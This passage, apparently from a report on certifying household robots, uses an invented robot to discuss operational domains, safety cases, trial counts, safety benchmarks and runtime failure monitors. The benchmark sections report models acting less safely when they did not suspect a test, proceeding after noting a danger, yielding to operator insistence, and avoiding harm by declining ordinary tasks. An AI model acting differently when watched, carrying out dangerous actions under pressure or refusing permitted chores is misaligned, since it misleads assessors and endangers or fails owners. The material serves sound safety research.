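Each stage also produces part of the safety case, and developers go back to earlier stages when they learn something new. If Alder's designers found in stage 6 that its wrist thermometer fails when wet, they would have to change the sensor or tighten the limits set in stage 1.

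Hawkins and colleagues call the description in the first stage an operational domain model, and an automated car's ODD is one example. They warn that the description can be too coarse or too fine. The category "doors" is too coarse for a robot that detects obstacles with laser light, because some doors are translucent. The category "people" is too coarse for a shuttle bus that has to respond differently to children and adults. A description that is too fine produces too many combinations to analyze.

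Stage 7 is particularly useful for robots that may acquire new tasks, because the safety case has to cover operation outside the domain as well as inside it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a farm robot whose domain includes rain but not snow. As rain turns to sleet and then snow, the robot may not detect when it has left its domain. They suggest operating within a smaller domain than the one tested. For example, a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h would use 12 km/h as its limit.

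SACE covers only the work before a system goes into use and assumes that someone has already decided what counts as sufficiently safe. It also depends on a list of what the system can do by itself. The office robot's list is short and notes that a person has to load the packages because the robot can't. A robot that accepts any instruction doesn't come with such a list, so its maker has to write one.

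### A separate risk assessment for each use

Makers of general-purpose AI software have the same difficulty. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), a report for the security company Trail of Bits, proposes ODDs for models that process both text and images and have many possible uses. Khlaaf argues that without a defined domain, a model has too many applications, and therefore too many risks, for anyone to assess.

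She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The description of a use has five categories: the application, the people involved, how harm could arise (such as through a sensor or the training data), protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at risk. An assessor lists the hazards that combinations of these could create, rates each by severity and likelihood, and repeats the process after adding safeguards.

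For a household robot, the first category would treat driving a car as a separate application from doing chores, so driving would need its own assessment. The second would require the maker to state what a supervising adult should do. Khlaaf warns that companies often put a person "in the loop" without specifying that person's role. Alder's entry doesn't specify it either, so the adult on the same floor might be asleep.

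Khlaaf developed the categories for AI in general, so they don't specifically cover load, grip force or the distance to a toddler. A robot maker would have to add these, and Khlaaf encourages users to extend the list. She also doesn't give a way to estimate how likely a hazard is, which she considers an open problem for AI systems. The lack of a method matters even more for a task that no robot has done before.

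### Whether an open-ended robot has a domain

Alder's maker might follow all this advice and still want approval for "anything around the house". The objection is that no one could write that description, because an ODD consists of statements about attributes and its author has to know the attributes first. Ironing adds the type of fabric and the heat of the iron, while changing a light bulb adds a stepladder and mains electricity. An open-ended robot can always be given another task, and each new task can bring attributes that nobody has listed.

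ISO 34503 is little help in describing the conditions and tasks a robot is approved for, because ISO describes the operational design domain (ODD) of a level 5 car, one that could drive itself everywhere, as "unlimited". An assessor can't use that word to decide whether a given situation is inside the ODD. Even a level 5 car also has only one task, driving.

The objection is right about approving a robot for everything it might attempt, but a domain only has to include what the maker is prepared to support with evidence. The practical dispute is therefore about how much of the robot's possible work one approval can cover.

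The most cautious approach is to approve one task at a time, as Khlaaf's separate assessments would require. In *Beyond the CES hype*, Corso (2026) makes a similar case for home robots, though about development rather than certification. He notes that carmakers started with basic cruise control, then added adaptive cruise control and lane following, and argues that robot makers should also solve one problem at a time. Corso is a professor of robotics and a co-founder of an AI company, and his article is an opinion piece, but the car industry's history supports his argument.

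The main drawback is the labour required. If one entry and its tests took two people a month, 200 chores would take more than 33 person-years. Households also have many jobs too small and rare to justify an entry, such as picking a sock out from behind the washing machine.

A maker could instead approve classes of task according to the worst harm they could credibly cause. Khlaaf's severity scale runs from minor, where an injury has no long-term effect, to catastrophic, which includes death and permanent total disability. She uses it to rate individual hazards, but a maker could adapt it to group tasks. One class might cover moving any dry, unpowered object that weighs less than 1 kg, is cooler than 40 °C and has no sharp edges. The sock, a cushion and a library book would then not need separate entries. The maker would also not have to estimate how likely an accident is in a task that nobody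 has tried.

But Alder weighs 35 kg and could fall on a toddler during any task, so strictly speaking, every task belongs in the most serious class. The maker would have to assess falls and collisions once for the whole robot, then sort tasks by the additional harm each could cause.

A bottle of heart tablets is a harder problem. It is dry, light, cool and blunt, so it meets every limit of the low-harm class, but a child could die if Alder tidied it onto a low shelf. Excluding medicines would fix that case, and the maker could also exclude batteries, cleaning products and anything placed near a heater, but it could never be sure that the list of exclusions was complete. Classes are probably a reasonable way to approve a robot to handle objects from a list of harmless types, while anything involving heat, blades, chemicals, medicines or vehicles should have its own entry.

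The third reply is to refuse general approval. Khlaaf compares AI with aviation, where an authority approves a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements, and no standard assessment covers a generic vehicle in every domain. On this view, an assessor could approve Alder for folding laundry and emptying a dishwasher within the stated limits, but would reject an application for "household tasks", however many successful demonstrations supported it.

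This is compatible with approving tasks one at a time, and it seems right while no one can say what evidence would support the wider claim. The comparison with aircraft is weaker once the robot is in use, because Alder's owner can ask for an unapproved task in one sentence, while an airliner can't be given a new kind of task just by asking. The certificate will then make no difference unless Alder can recognise that the request is outside its approved domain.

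## Testing whether approval for one task covers another

Suppose the maker of Alder, the invented household robot, has approved it to empty a dishwasher, and an owner now wants it to carry a pan of hot water from the hob to the sink. In both jobs Alder picks up a kitchen object and puts it down a few steps away, so the maker may treat the second as a small extension of the first. An assessor can check whether that is justified by going through the evidence in the safety case for emptying the dishwasher piece by piece.

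### A safety case for emptying a dishwasher

A safety case consists of a claim, the context in which the claim should hold, an argument and the evidence. A shortened version for the dishwasher might be:

- The claim is that a dangerous event, meaning anything that could injure a person, happens in fewer than one run in 1,000.
- The context is the approved entry for the chore, with its cool ceramic and plastic dishes, dry floor and empty metre around the robot, plus the hardware and software versions that the maker tested.
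- The argument is that Alder could hurt someone in five ways, and that the maker has made each of them rare enough. Alder could hit a person, fall on one, drop a dish, pick up something hot or sharp, or respond badly when it reaches a limit.
- The evidence is the set of test results, measurements and analyses for each of those hazards.

A folder of test reports needs the argument to be a safety case, because without it a reader can't tell which hazard each report concerns or whether some hazard has no report.

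In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue that household robots should meet their safety requirements even when they can't complete a task.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires a safety case and lists subjects it should address, but sets no minimum performance. Developers using the University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) build the safety argument for a system's learned parts in six stages. They define the component's role in safety, set its requirements, manage the data, train the model, verify it and deploy it. For the network that detects people near Alder, they might specify how often it may miss a crouching adult, then show that the training and test images include enough crouching adults. If none of the images contain steam,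 the tests don't show how well the network detects people through it, which matters once Alder carries hot water.

### The same case with a pan of hot water

Suppose the pan is 20 cm wide and holds two litres of water at 90 °C. Together, the pan and water weigh 3 kg, well under Alder's 5 kg limit. The sink is three metres away.

| Evidence from the dishwasher case | Status for the pan | Reason |
|---|---|---|
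| Shock and fire tests of the charger | Survives | Alder charges the same way whatever it carries. |
| Test that the speed limiter works with loads up to 5 kg | Survives | The pan is within the tested load, though the speed limit itself may be too high for water. |
| Detection of people and animals | Repeat | Steam can fog the cameras and the pan can block their view. |
| Balance tests | Repeat | Alder walks further and the load shifts as the water moves. |
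| Collision force of an empty hand | Repeat | The pan adds 3 kg, and a gentle bump could still spill the water. |
| Test that an adult can intervene | Repeat | The adult has much less time. |
| Runs without a dangerous drop | Void | The runs involved cool, dry dishes and a different grip. |
| Test that Alder rejects anything above 40 °C | Void | The new task requires Alder to carry something this test would make it reject. |
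| Test that Alder puts the dish down and steps back at a limit | Void | The nearest clear surface may be within a toddler's reach. |

Evidence about one part of the robot often still applies to a new task, but evidence about the outcome of the whole chore mostly doesn't. For each result, the assessor can check which limits in the dishwasher entry the test relied on. If the pan changes one of those limits, the maker has to repeat the test. If the new task requires behaviour that the old test counted as a failure, more runs of the old test won't help.

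Even evidence that still applies to the new task needs careful interpretation, because stopping can itself cause a scald, as with the roasting tin. If Alder stops from 0.5 m/s in a tenth of a second, it slows at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity. That would push the water roughly 5 cm up the front of the pan, and possibly over the rim.

The claim may also have to change. Two litres of nearly boiling water can do far more harm than a broken plate, so one dangerous event in 1,000 runs may be too many.

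### What six UK bodies asked for

Regulators have raised the same concern about changing a robot's task. On 2 September 2024, UK regulatory and assurance bodies met researchers and companies at the University of Manchester to discuss robots that inspect places such as railways, nuclear sites and piers. The six bodies were the Health and Safety Executive, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the Rail Safety and Standards Board, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the Environment Agency and the Civil Aviation Authority.

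Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics*, report that participants saw difficulties in repurposing robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits. Participants also wanted developers to consider carefully the implications of new or changed functions. The published answers are anonymous, so readers cannot attribute the concern to a particular regulator, and they include no example.

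The participants were more detailed about the evidence they wanted. They asked for:

- a safety case begun early in the design, with a systematic hazard analysis and evidence in proportion to the complexity of the robot's function
- explicit assumptions about what the robot can do and what its surroundings are like
- coverage of every mode of operation, including the fallback modes it uses after a failure
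- measures against foreseeable misuse by operators, and evidence that people can intervene
- tests showing that the safety system is independent of the AI
- simulation and physical tests, with trials in restricted environments before wider deployment

The request for explicit assumptions is probably the most useful one for Alder. If the dishwasher case states that every object is below 40 °C, any reader can see that the pan breaks that assumption.

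Abeywickrama and colleagues also recommend reference cases, which are templates that developers can adapt. Alder's maker could reuse the structure of the dishwasher argument for the pan, but would still need new evidence. The bodies discussed professional inspection robots, so for a household robot their list is a guide, not official requirements. The list also doesn't specify how many trials are enough.

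### How many trials a task needs

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of a dangerous event. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing none in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking natural logarithms gives

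n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Twenty trials per task is typical in robotics research. If none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14% (the approximation gives 15%). To lower that bound to one in 1,000, the maker needs about 3,000 trials without a dangerous event. At five minutes each, these take 250 hours. Fifty tasks would take 12,500 robot-hours, or about 17 months for one robot working day and night. This excludes the time someone spends reloading the dishwasher or refilling the pan.

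A good robot can also fail this test. If Alder's true rate were one in 10,000, it would have about a 26% chance of at least one dangerous event in 3,000 trials. With one event, the bound becomes about 4.7/n, so the maker would need roughly 4,740 trials to support the same claim. The maker should decide before testing whether to allow for one event. If it keeps adding trials until the robot passes, it no longer has a 95% bound.

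Even one dangerous event in 1,000 runs may be too many. If 10,000 households each used Alder once a day, there would be ten such events a day. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million trials, or 250,000 robot-hours for a single task. For rare, severe injuries, the maker therefore needs evidence other than a count of successful runs. The same is true for driving, where the required mileage is enormous.

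### When 3,000 trials are worth less than 3,000

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but trials in the same kitchen share its lighting, floor and dishwasher. Suppose the maker runs 100 trials in each of 30 kitchens and sees no failures. If the main danger is a fault that appears only in certain kitchens, the maker has effectively tested 30 cases, and the fault could still appear in up to about 10% of kitchens.

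*SayDo* (Alt, 2026), a test of how safely AI models control robots, treats each task, rather than each run, as the unit of evidence. The benchmark has 11,480 runs but only eleven tasks, and the objects stayed in the same places when a task was repeated. The main result is a rise of 33 percentage points in unsafe actions, with a 95% interval of 22 to 43 points. Counting every run as independent would have made the interval about half as wide and overstated how much was known.

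Trials that are supposed to be identical may also differ. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) describes a stability test in which a 500 g steel ball swings from a fixed height into a standing Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot's feet start in the same place each time, but its controller shifts its body slightly, so the ball hits a different area. Differences between laboratories can be larger. *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement* (Norton, 2025) cites a comparison in which two laboratories ran the same pouring, scooping, insertion and zipping tests, and the results varied by about 20%.

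Some variety is useful because owners' homes vary too, but it is a problem if the maker's trials don't resemble what owners do. For example, testers who know that Alder has trouble with wet mugs may dry them without thinking, which a household in a hurry won't do.

A general-purpose AI model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. In Alt's experiment, one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous runs when its written reasoning showed this suspicion and in 39% when it didn't. The difference might partly reflect which tasks looked like tests, but it is a reason not to assume that a model will behave the same way at home as in the laboratory.

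The count also depends on noticing every dangerous event, so the robot shouldn't judge its own trials. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's new model for planning robot tasks correctly judged how far a task had progressed, on a five-step scale, 57.4% of the time. That was better than the competing models they tested, but it is far too inaccurate to measure a failure rate of one in 1,000.

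Finally, a software update may change p. If the maker fixes a fault after trial 2,000 and then runs 1,000 more trials, only those 1,000 test the new version. The maker can count the first 2,000 only if it has evidence that the fix didn't affect the behaviour they tested.

### Ways to need fewer trials

Limits on force and speed can save the most work because they can apply to every task. If a separate controller keeps Alder's empty hand below 0.5 m/s, the maker doesn't need a new collision test for each chore the robot does empty-handed. The evidence should come from measurements on the real robot. Fraunhofer IPA's *Test Benches* describes how the institute measures collision loads with a certified device and compares them with ISO/TS 15066, ISO's guidance on contact between people and industrial robots.

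Test evidence applies only to the operating mode that engineers tested. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) reports collision tests of a robot with a target speed of 0.3 m/s when working autonomously. Under remote control, it moved faster and exceeded the acceptable impact force. Its camera usually detected obstacles but wasn't safety-rated, so only the bumper counted as a safety function. Force limits don't cover the non-collision hazards that Sinha and colleagues describe, such as spilled hot water.

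Grouping tasks by hazard can also save a lot of testing time. If the maker sorts fifty tasks into eight groups and fully tests only the most dangerous task in each, the main trials take 2,000 hours instead of 12,500. The maker could also run 60 trials of each of the other 42 tasks to look for unexpected problems, which would add 210 hours. The maker needs a hazard analysis to justify the groups, and the most dangerous task in a group isn't always obvious. With hot liquids, for example, oil may cause worse burns than water, but a full pan of water may spill more often, so the maker might have to test both.

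Fraunhofer IPA's *Humanoid Capabilities Navigator* groups tasks by the abilities they require. Doing so here would be a mistake, because tasks that require similar abilities can carry different risks. A robot needs almost the same abilities to handle a pan of hot water as a pan of cold water, but the hot water can scald a child.

The maker can also reuse evidence for shared skills such as walking, grasping and putting things down. If Alder moves ten dishes in each run, 3,000 runs include 30,000 grasps. If none of those grasps leads to a dangerous drop, the upper bound on the rate of dangerous drops is about one in 10,000 grasps. That figure doesn't apply to the pan, because its weight and the grip it needs are different, but it might apply to a chore with similar dishes.

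The risks of the separate skills add up. If a chore has five steps, and the upper bound on each step's risk of dangerous failure is one in 1,000, the whole chore could fail dangerously up to about five times in 1,000. The maker also needs to test complete chores, because a robot may do two steps separately but fail when one instruction combines them, as Zhou and colleagues found with the bowl and the stove.

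Simulation can run thousands of trials without damaging anything. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) uses a video-generating model as the simulator. The team argues that such models are useful for the whole range of robot evaluation, whereas earlier work had mostly used them for situations similar to the training data.

Hot water is a poor candidate for simulation because, as Alt warns, simulated liquids, glass and fabric differ significantly from real ones. Before counting simulated runs, Alder's maker should run the same cases in the simulator and in a real kitchen, and check that the simulator predicts the failures as well as the successes. If real failures are rare, 200 matched runs may include none. The engineers would then have to provoke some, with a wet handle or an overfull pan of cold water, to see whether the simulated pan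 spills when the real one does.

### Tests of the robot's body

Assessors can already commission independent tests of a humanoid's hardware. Fraunhofer IPA (2026) has developed a benchmark that covers six areas: basic abilities such as walking speed and grip force, complex abilities such as climbing stairs, suitability for cleanrooms, functional safety, cybersecurity, and energy use. The safety tests cover stability on different surfaces, collision force, obstacle detection, and what the robot does after a failure. Customers can order the whole benchmark or individual parts.

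The institute first applied all of it to a Unitree G1 delivered in May 2025, an EDU-4 model with three-fingered hands and firmware version 1.04. The robot stabilised itself well and might be suitable for fairly strict cleanrooms. But the force of its collisions could exceed 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50 kg person and far above the pain thresholds in the standard. The researchers also found a Bluetooth flaw that let an attacker take complete control of the robot remotely. A full battery lasted 2 hours 49 minutes when the robot stood still, and 1 hour 49 minutes with a mix of standing and walking.

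These results can rule a robot out. The G1 tested should not work within reach of people without further protection, whatever the task. A robot that did well would still need tests for its actual jobs, because the benchmark covers generic abilities rather than specific tasks such as carrying a full pan past a dog. The results also apply only to the version tested. The institute says the Bluetooth flaw no longer exists, so at least one finding was already out of date when it published them.

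### Tests of the robot's judgement

Other benchmarks test whether the AI model recognises danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts. The first has 319 written scenarios based on US hospital reports, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. The second has 287 generated videos, some of which lead up to an injury. The third has 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body, such as a 20 kg lifting limit, and the model has to point to objects that the robot may handle.

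The best models available in September 2025 identified the type of injury in the written scenarios 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at judging what an action would do, and worse still with video, where GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower than with text. In the image test, models broke the rules between 38.6% and 75% of the time, so accuracy on general questions about injuries was weak evidence that a model would stay within its own robot's limits.

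Those models are now more than a year old, so assessors shouldn't base decisions about a current robot on their scores. Jindal and colleagues also trained a model on 200 similar examples, and it had a lower violation rate than any of the major models. That is encouraging, but it means an assessor should ask whether a maker trained its model on material like the test. Whatever the score, pointing at a safe object in a picture doesn't show that the robot can pick it up safely.

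Google DeepMind's successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to what a robot does. It tests whether the model that plans a task will refuse unsafe actions, predict whether a task is possible and ask a person for help when it is uncertain, according to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. The announcement gives no scores. *ARC* (2026) objects that ASIMOV-Agentic neither certifies the whole system nor settles what a particular robot may do at a particular site. The objection is right, although ARC is promoting its own scheme to fill that gap. Safety also depends on timing, since a correct decision to stop can be too late if it comes two seconds after a robot starts to spill hot water. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reviews the available safety benchmarks and finds none that measures, on real robots, whether the complete system responds in time.

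Newer models can score very well on one test and still behave dangerously in another. In *EmbodiSafety* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 had a harm score of zero, and GPT-6 Astra's was at most 1.3 out of 100. But in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water and Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. EmbodiSafety also measures over-reaction, which means treating harmless situations as dangerous. Opus 5.5 scored 42.1 on this in longer sequences and 49.2 in single snapshots. A model can avoid harm in a test partly by over-reacting.

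Of these tests, Alt's SayDo is the most relevant to whether approval carries over, because it keeps the task the same and changes only whether the model answers questions about an imagined robot or controls a simulated arm. It tested six models on eleven laboratory and kitchen tasks, each combining an ordinary instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, someone asks the robot to move a knife, and the only free space is a child's toy box.

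Unsafe actions rose from 14% of runs in chat to 47% in the simulator. The three open-weight models accounted for the increase. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, went from 2% to 80%, so an assessor who had approved it on its chat answers would have greatly underestimated how often it would act unsafely with the robot. The three closed models showed no measurable increase. In 73% of all unsafe runs, the model had pointed out the danger before going ahead.

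Ten of the tasks also had a version with a safe way to do the job. The table shows what the models did in these versions when they controlled the robot step by step, either through text or in the simulator.

| Model | Acted unsafely | Did the job safely | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66% | 23% | 11% |
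| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3% | 53% | 44% |

The two GPT models avoided harm here mostly by not doing the job. An owner may not tolerate that for long, so the zero is less reassuring than it looks.

Test details can also change a model's score a great deal. On the versions without a safe option, Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original dangerous instruction in 2 of 220 step-by-step runs, but complied in 54 more after the operator insisted. That insistence raised its unsafe rate from about 1% to 25%. Alt cautions that good scores on eleven simulated tasks don't certify a model as safe for use on robots.

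Assessors can run such tests themselves. With the software described in *Inspect Robots* (2026), researchers set up a small safety benchmark and tested the first model in under two days, then needed three to eight hours for each additional model. The benchmark had only four unsafe instructions, so it's a quick check for obvious failures. An assessor could use the same software to write two versions of a hot-water task for Alder, one with a toddler sitting in front of the sink and one with an empty floor. Alder should decline or wait in the first version and carry the pan in the second, and the assessor should score both.

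## Keeping a robot within its limits during use

Alder, the invented household robot, is approved only for laundry, tidying and dishes. Suppose its owner asks it to carry a pan of hot water to the sink. The maker has six main ways to keep Alder from doing so. From strongest to weakest, they are a body that can't do the task, a separate controller that limits force, speed and location, a list of permitted tasks, a runtime monitor, a model that refuses the request, and a warning.

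These methods follow much the same order as in ISO 12100, and the stronger ones depend less on anyone recognising the danger. If Alder's arm is too weak to lift the pan, nobody has to notice that the water is hot, but a monitor only helps if it detects that something is wrong.

### A body that can't do the task

If Alder could lift only 1 kg, it couldn't lift the 3 kg pan off the hob, no matter how the owner worded the request or what went wrong in the software. Sinha and colleagues suggest moving more protection into hardware, because people can get around a model's safeguards with clever instructions or by tampering with the software. Their examples include sensors that authenticate their data and parts that detect tampering.

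A weak arm reduces the hazard but does not remove it. Alder could still carry a mug of tea, which is enough to scald a toddler badly. The owner could also put the pan on a trolley and ask Alder to push it.

This method can make a robot much less useful, since the weaker arm couldn't lift wet washing either. Limiting what a robot can physically do works best against hazards that require an ability none of the approved chores need. For example, a robot on small wheels can't climb a loft ladder, and it loses little usefulness if all its chores are on one floor. It could still roll off the top stair, however.

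### Limits outside the model

An independent limiter is a small controller between the robot's vision-language-action model (VLA) and its motors. It reads speed and force from its own sensors, compares them with fixed limits many times a second, and slows or blocks any command that would exceed those limits. The VLA can't change the limits. The limiter's program only makes simple comparisons, so engineers can read and test all of it.

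Limiting speed is particularly effective because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed. The 35 kg Alder carries 17.5 joules at 1 m/s and about 4.4 joules at 0.5 m/s. However, a 10-metre trip takes 20 seconds at the lower speed instead of 10.

A limit on where Alder can go could keep it at least a metre from the hob. That would prevent it from reaching the pan, but also from putting dry pots in the cupboard beside the hob. The boundary depends on the robot's estimate of its own position, so a 60 cm error in that estimate shifts the boundary by 60 cm. The maker may therefore prefer a beacon or floor marker that the limiter can detect directly.

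As with the kitchen knife, these limits do not depend on what Alder is holding. The maker could set a lower speed for liquids, but then some part of the robot would have to recognise a liquid, and the limiter would depend on that judgement.

### Lists of permitted tasks

A program can check each request against a list of permitted tasks before passing it to the VLA. If a language model does the matching, it might accept an unlisted request that resembles a permitted task. For example, it might accept "Put the pan in the sink" because carrying plates to the sink is on the list. The maker could block every unlisted request by making the owner choose from a menu, but then the owner could no longer just tell the robot what to do.

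As the errand for butter showed, the list has to cover intermediate steps as well as goals. A task can also be on the list but unsafe at that moment. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, give the example of a care robot that a caregiver sends to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the people there and bring water if they need it. They propose checks at three stages:

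1. Before the robot moves, software checks the plan against the caregiver's request, the rules of the place and the caregiver's authority to give the order.
2. When sensor data arrive, software checks whether the robot is inside its operational design domain and how much it may do there. Room 15 is off limits during a clinical procedure, so the robot skips it. The corridor to room 12 is dim, but the robot may use it at a lower speed.
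3. While the robot moves, a controller keeps checking the motion itself.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single check can do all of this, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. Even a perfect filter on the caregiver's words couldn't detect the procedure in room 15. Their position paper is about agents based on language models and reports no robot trial, but the example shows why a task list needs a check on current conditions.

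An error is also more likely across all the stages than in any one of them. If each works correctly 99% of the time, the chance that all three do is at least 97%, even if their failures are related. In the worst case, a robot that receives 20 requests a day would have about four lapses a week. Few of these would cause an accident, but they are a reason to keep the physical limits as well.

### What a runtime monitor measures

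A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the robot is still within its limits. The simplest kind compares sensor readings with the stated conditions. Alder's dishwasher entry requires 100 lux, so a light sensor can raise an alarm when somebody turns off the lamp.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance developed a more complex version for automated parking. Their monitor feeds readings such as light, fog and speed into a Bayesian network, a model that combines probabilities. The network estimates how likely the car's object detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is. A monitor like this can't respond to a condition that nobody listed or that the robot has no sensor for.

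Other monitors detect unfamiliar input. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, built one called FAIL-Detect that learns only from successful runs:

1. A small network learns to give low scores to camera images and robot readings like those in successful runs, and higher scores to unfamiliar ones.
2. The robot completes the task several more times while software records how the score varies from moment to moment. The software then sets a threshold that only a chosen share of successful runs, such as 5%, should ever cross. Statisticians call this conformal prediction.
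3. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when the score crosses the threshold.

The 5% figure holds only if later runs resemble those in step 2, and a new task breaks that condition.

FAIL-Detect's best versions averaged about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation and 74% on real robots. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the monitor flags and the share of successes it doesn't flag, so guessing would score 50%. These averages seem to use the best version for each case. If so, a maker who has to choose one version in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

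In one test, a real robot cleaned up a spill with a green towel, although its training data contained only white and grey ones. In another, it had to fold a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar blue spatula. When the researchers kept the monitor's thresholds from the familiar conditions, most versions of the monitor became less accurate, and at times it flagged almost every run, including the successful ones.

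Unfamiliar input is only a rough sign that a robot has left its limits. A green towel may be unfamiliar to the robot but makes little difference to safety. A pan of hot water can look just like a pan of cold water, so an unfamiliarity score based on camera images may not rise at all. Sinha and colleagues point out that unfamiliar input is also getting harder to define, because many robot models build on components trained on data from across the internet.

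### Monitors that predict failure

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that reads a VLA's internal values, the numbers the network computes between receiving an image and producing a movement. When a robot starts to fail, these values tend to fall in the same region, even on different tasks. A small network trained on successful and failed runs turns the values into a score in less than a millisecond.

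Across four simulated set-ups, one version of the monitor averaged 81 out of 100 on familiar tasks and 78 on tasks that weren't in its training data. These figures are the percentage chance that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, so guessing would give 50. The researchers also tested the monitor on 13 real-robot tasks, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. In two of the examples they show, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its hand. An alarm that late could still call for help with a dropped towel, but it wouldn't prevent a spill if the robot dropped a pan of hot water.

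*VLA-FAIL* (2026) presents a monitor that needs no recordings of failures. It checks whether the model's internal values are unusual and whether successive planned movements agree with each other.

In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to get earlier alarms by training their monitor, VLA-TuG, on the moments before each failure. Its score is the share of failures it flagged in time, averaged over false-alarm rates of up to 40%. Random alarms at the start of each run would score 20 out of 100.

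In simulation, VLA-TuG scored 67.8 on familiar tasks and 39.0 on tasks that needed a skill missing from its training data. On a real robot, it scored 47.6 on familiar tasks and 25.8 on an unfamiliar one, where a version of the SAFE monitor scored 25.1. Based on these results, which are the most relevant to task creep, early warning seems only slightly better than chance when a real robot does a new task.

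VLA-TuG does have a useful way to show, before launch, that a monitor isn't good enough. The maker chooses a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures to catch in time, and the software sets no threshold if the calibration data don't support both. An assessor can then at least ask for something else. In simulated tests, the software set no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 cases, depending on the target. Where it did set one, the false-alarm rate on unfamiliar tasks stayed within the target in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for older methods.

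These monitors predict whether the robot will complete its task, so they can't keep it to approved tasks. If Alder carries the hot water smoothly to the sink, the monitor has no failure to predict, even though the task was outside Alder's limits. The maker still needs a task list or a temperature sensor to stop Alder from doing this.

### The false-alarm rate in practice

A monitor may raise many more false alarms than its maker planned. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) set several monitors to flag 5% of successful runs in simulation, then tested them on new runs. *MOON* (2026) gives similar figures for robots that follow directions to a destination. "Steps since progress" in the table counts how long the robot's hand has barely moved.

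| Monitor | Target false-alarm rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE-style, reading OpenVLA-OFT's internal values | 5% | 26.5% |
| Steps since progress, with OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 7.25% |
| Steps since progress, with π0.5 | 5% | 7.04% |
| Disagreement between possible movements, with π0.5 | 5% | 2.3% |
| *MOON*, first navigation benchmark | 10% | 13.0% |
| *MOON*, second navigation benchmark | 7.5% | 8.0% |

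The researchers tested the SAFE-style monitor on tasks they had held back from its training, but tested the two simpler kinds of monitor on new runs of familiar tasks. This difference probably explains much of the excess.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also found a testing flaw that can make failure monitors look better than they are. All 262 failures in their data ran until the time limit, so a score that only counted elapsed time could separate failures from successes perfectly. When they looked only at the early part of each run, the steps-since-progress score fell from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An assessor should check whether the failed runs in a monitor's test were longer than the successful ones.

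### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if few requests are outside the limits. Suppose owners make 10,000 requests and 100 of them are outside the limits. A monitor that catches 95% of these raises 95 correct alarms. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, it raises 495 false ones. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct.

Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula. Let π be the share of requests outside the limits, T the share of these that the monitor catches, and F the share of acceptable requests that it wrongly flags. The chance that an alarm is right is

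πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

If 1% of requests are bad (π = 0.01) and the monitor catches 95% of them (T = 0.95) but wrongly flags 5% of acceptable requests (F = 0.05), 16% of its alarms are right. Catching every bad request would raise this only to 17%. For half the alarms to be right, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about 1% of acceptable requests. If it wrongly flagged 26.5%, the rate measured for the SAFE-style monitor, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be right.

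The same formula explains why test results can look much better than this. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58% to 71% of their monitor's alarms should be right, depending on the target, but failures are far more common in their data. If only one run in 100 failed, at most about 6% of the alarms from a monitor with a 15% false-alarm rate would be right.

False alarms take time and attention to handle. If 10,000 households each made ten requests a day, the rates in the example would produce 5,900 alarms a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would occupy about 25 remote employees on eight-hour shifts, and the monitor would still miss 50 requests a day that it should have flagged. Sinha and colleagues warn that a robot that asks for help too often can overwhelm its operators. If the alarms go to the owner instead, the owner is likely to start approving requests without checking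 them, since five out of six alarms are false.

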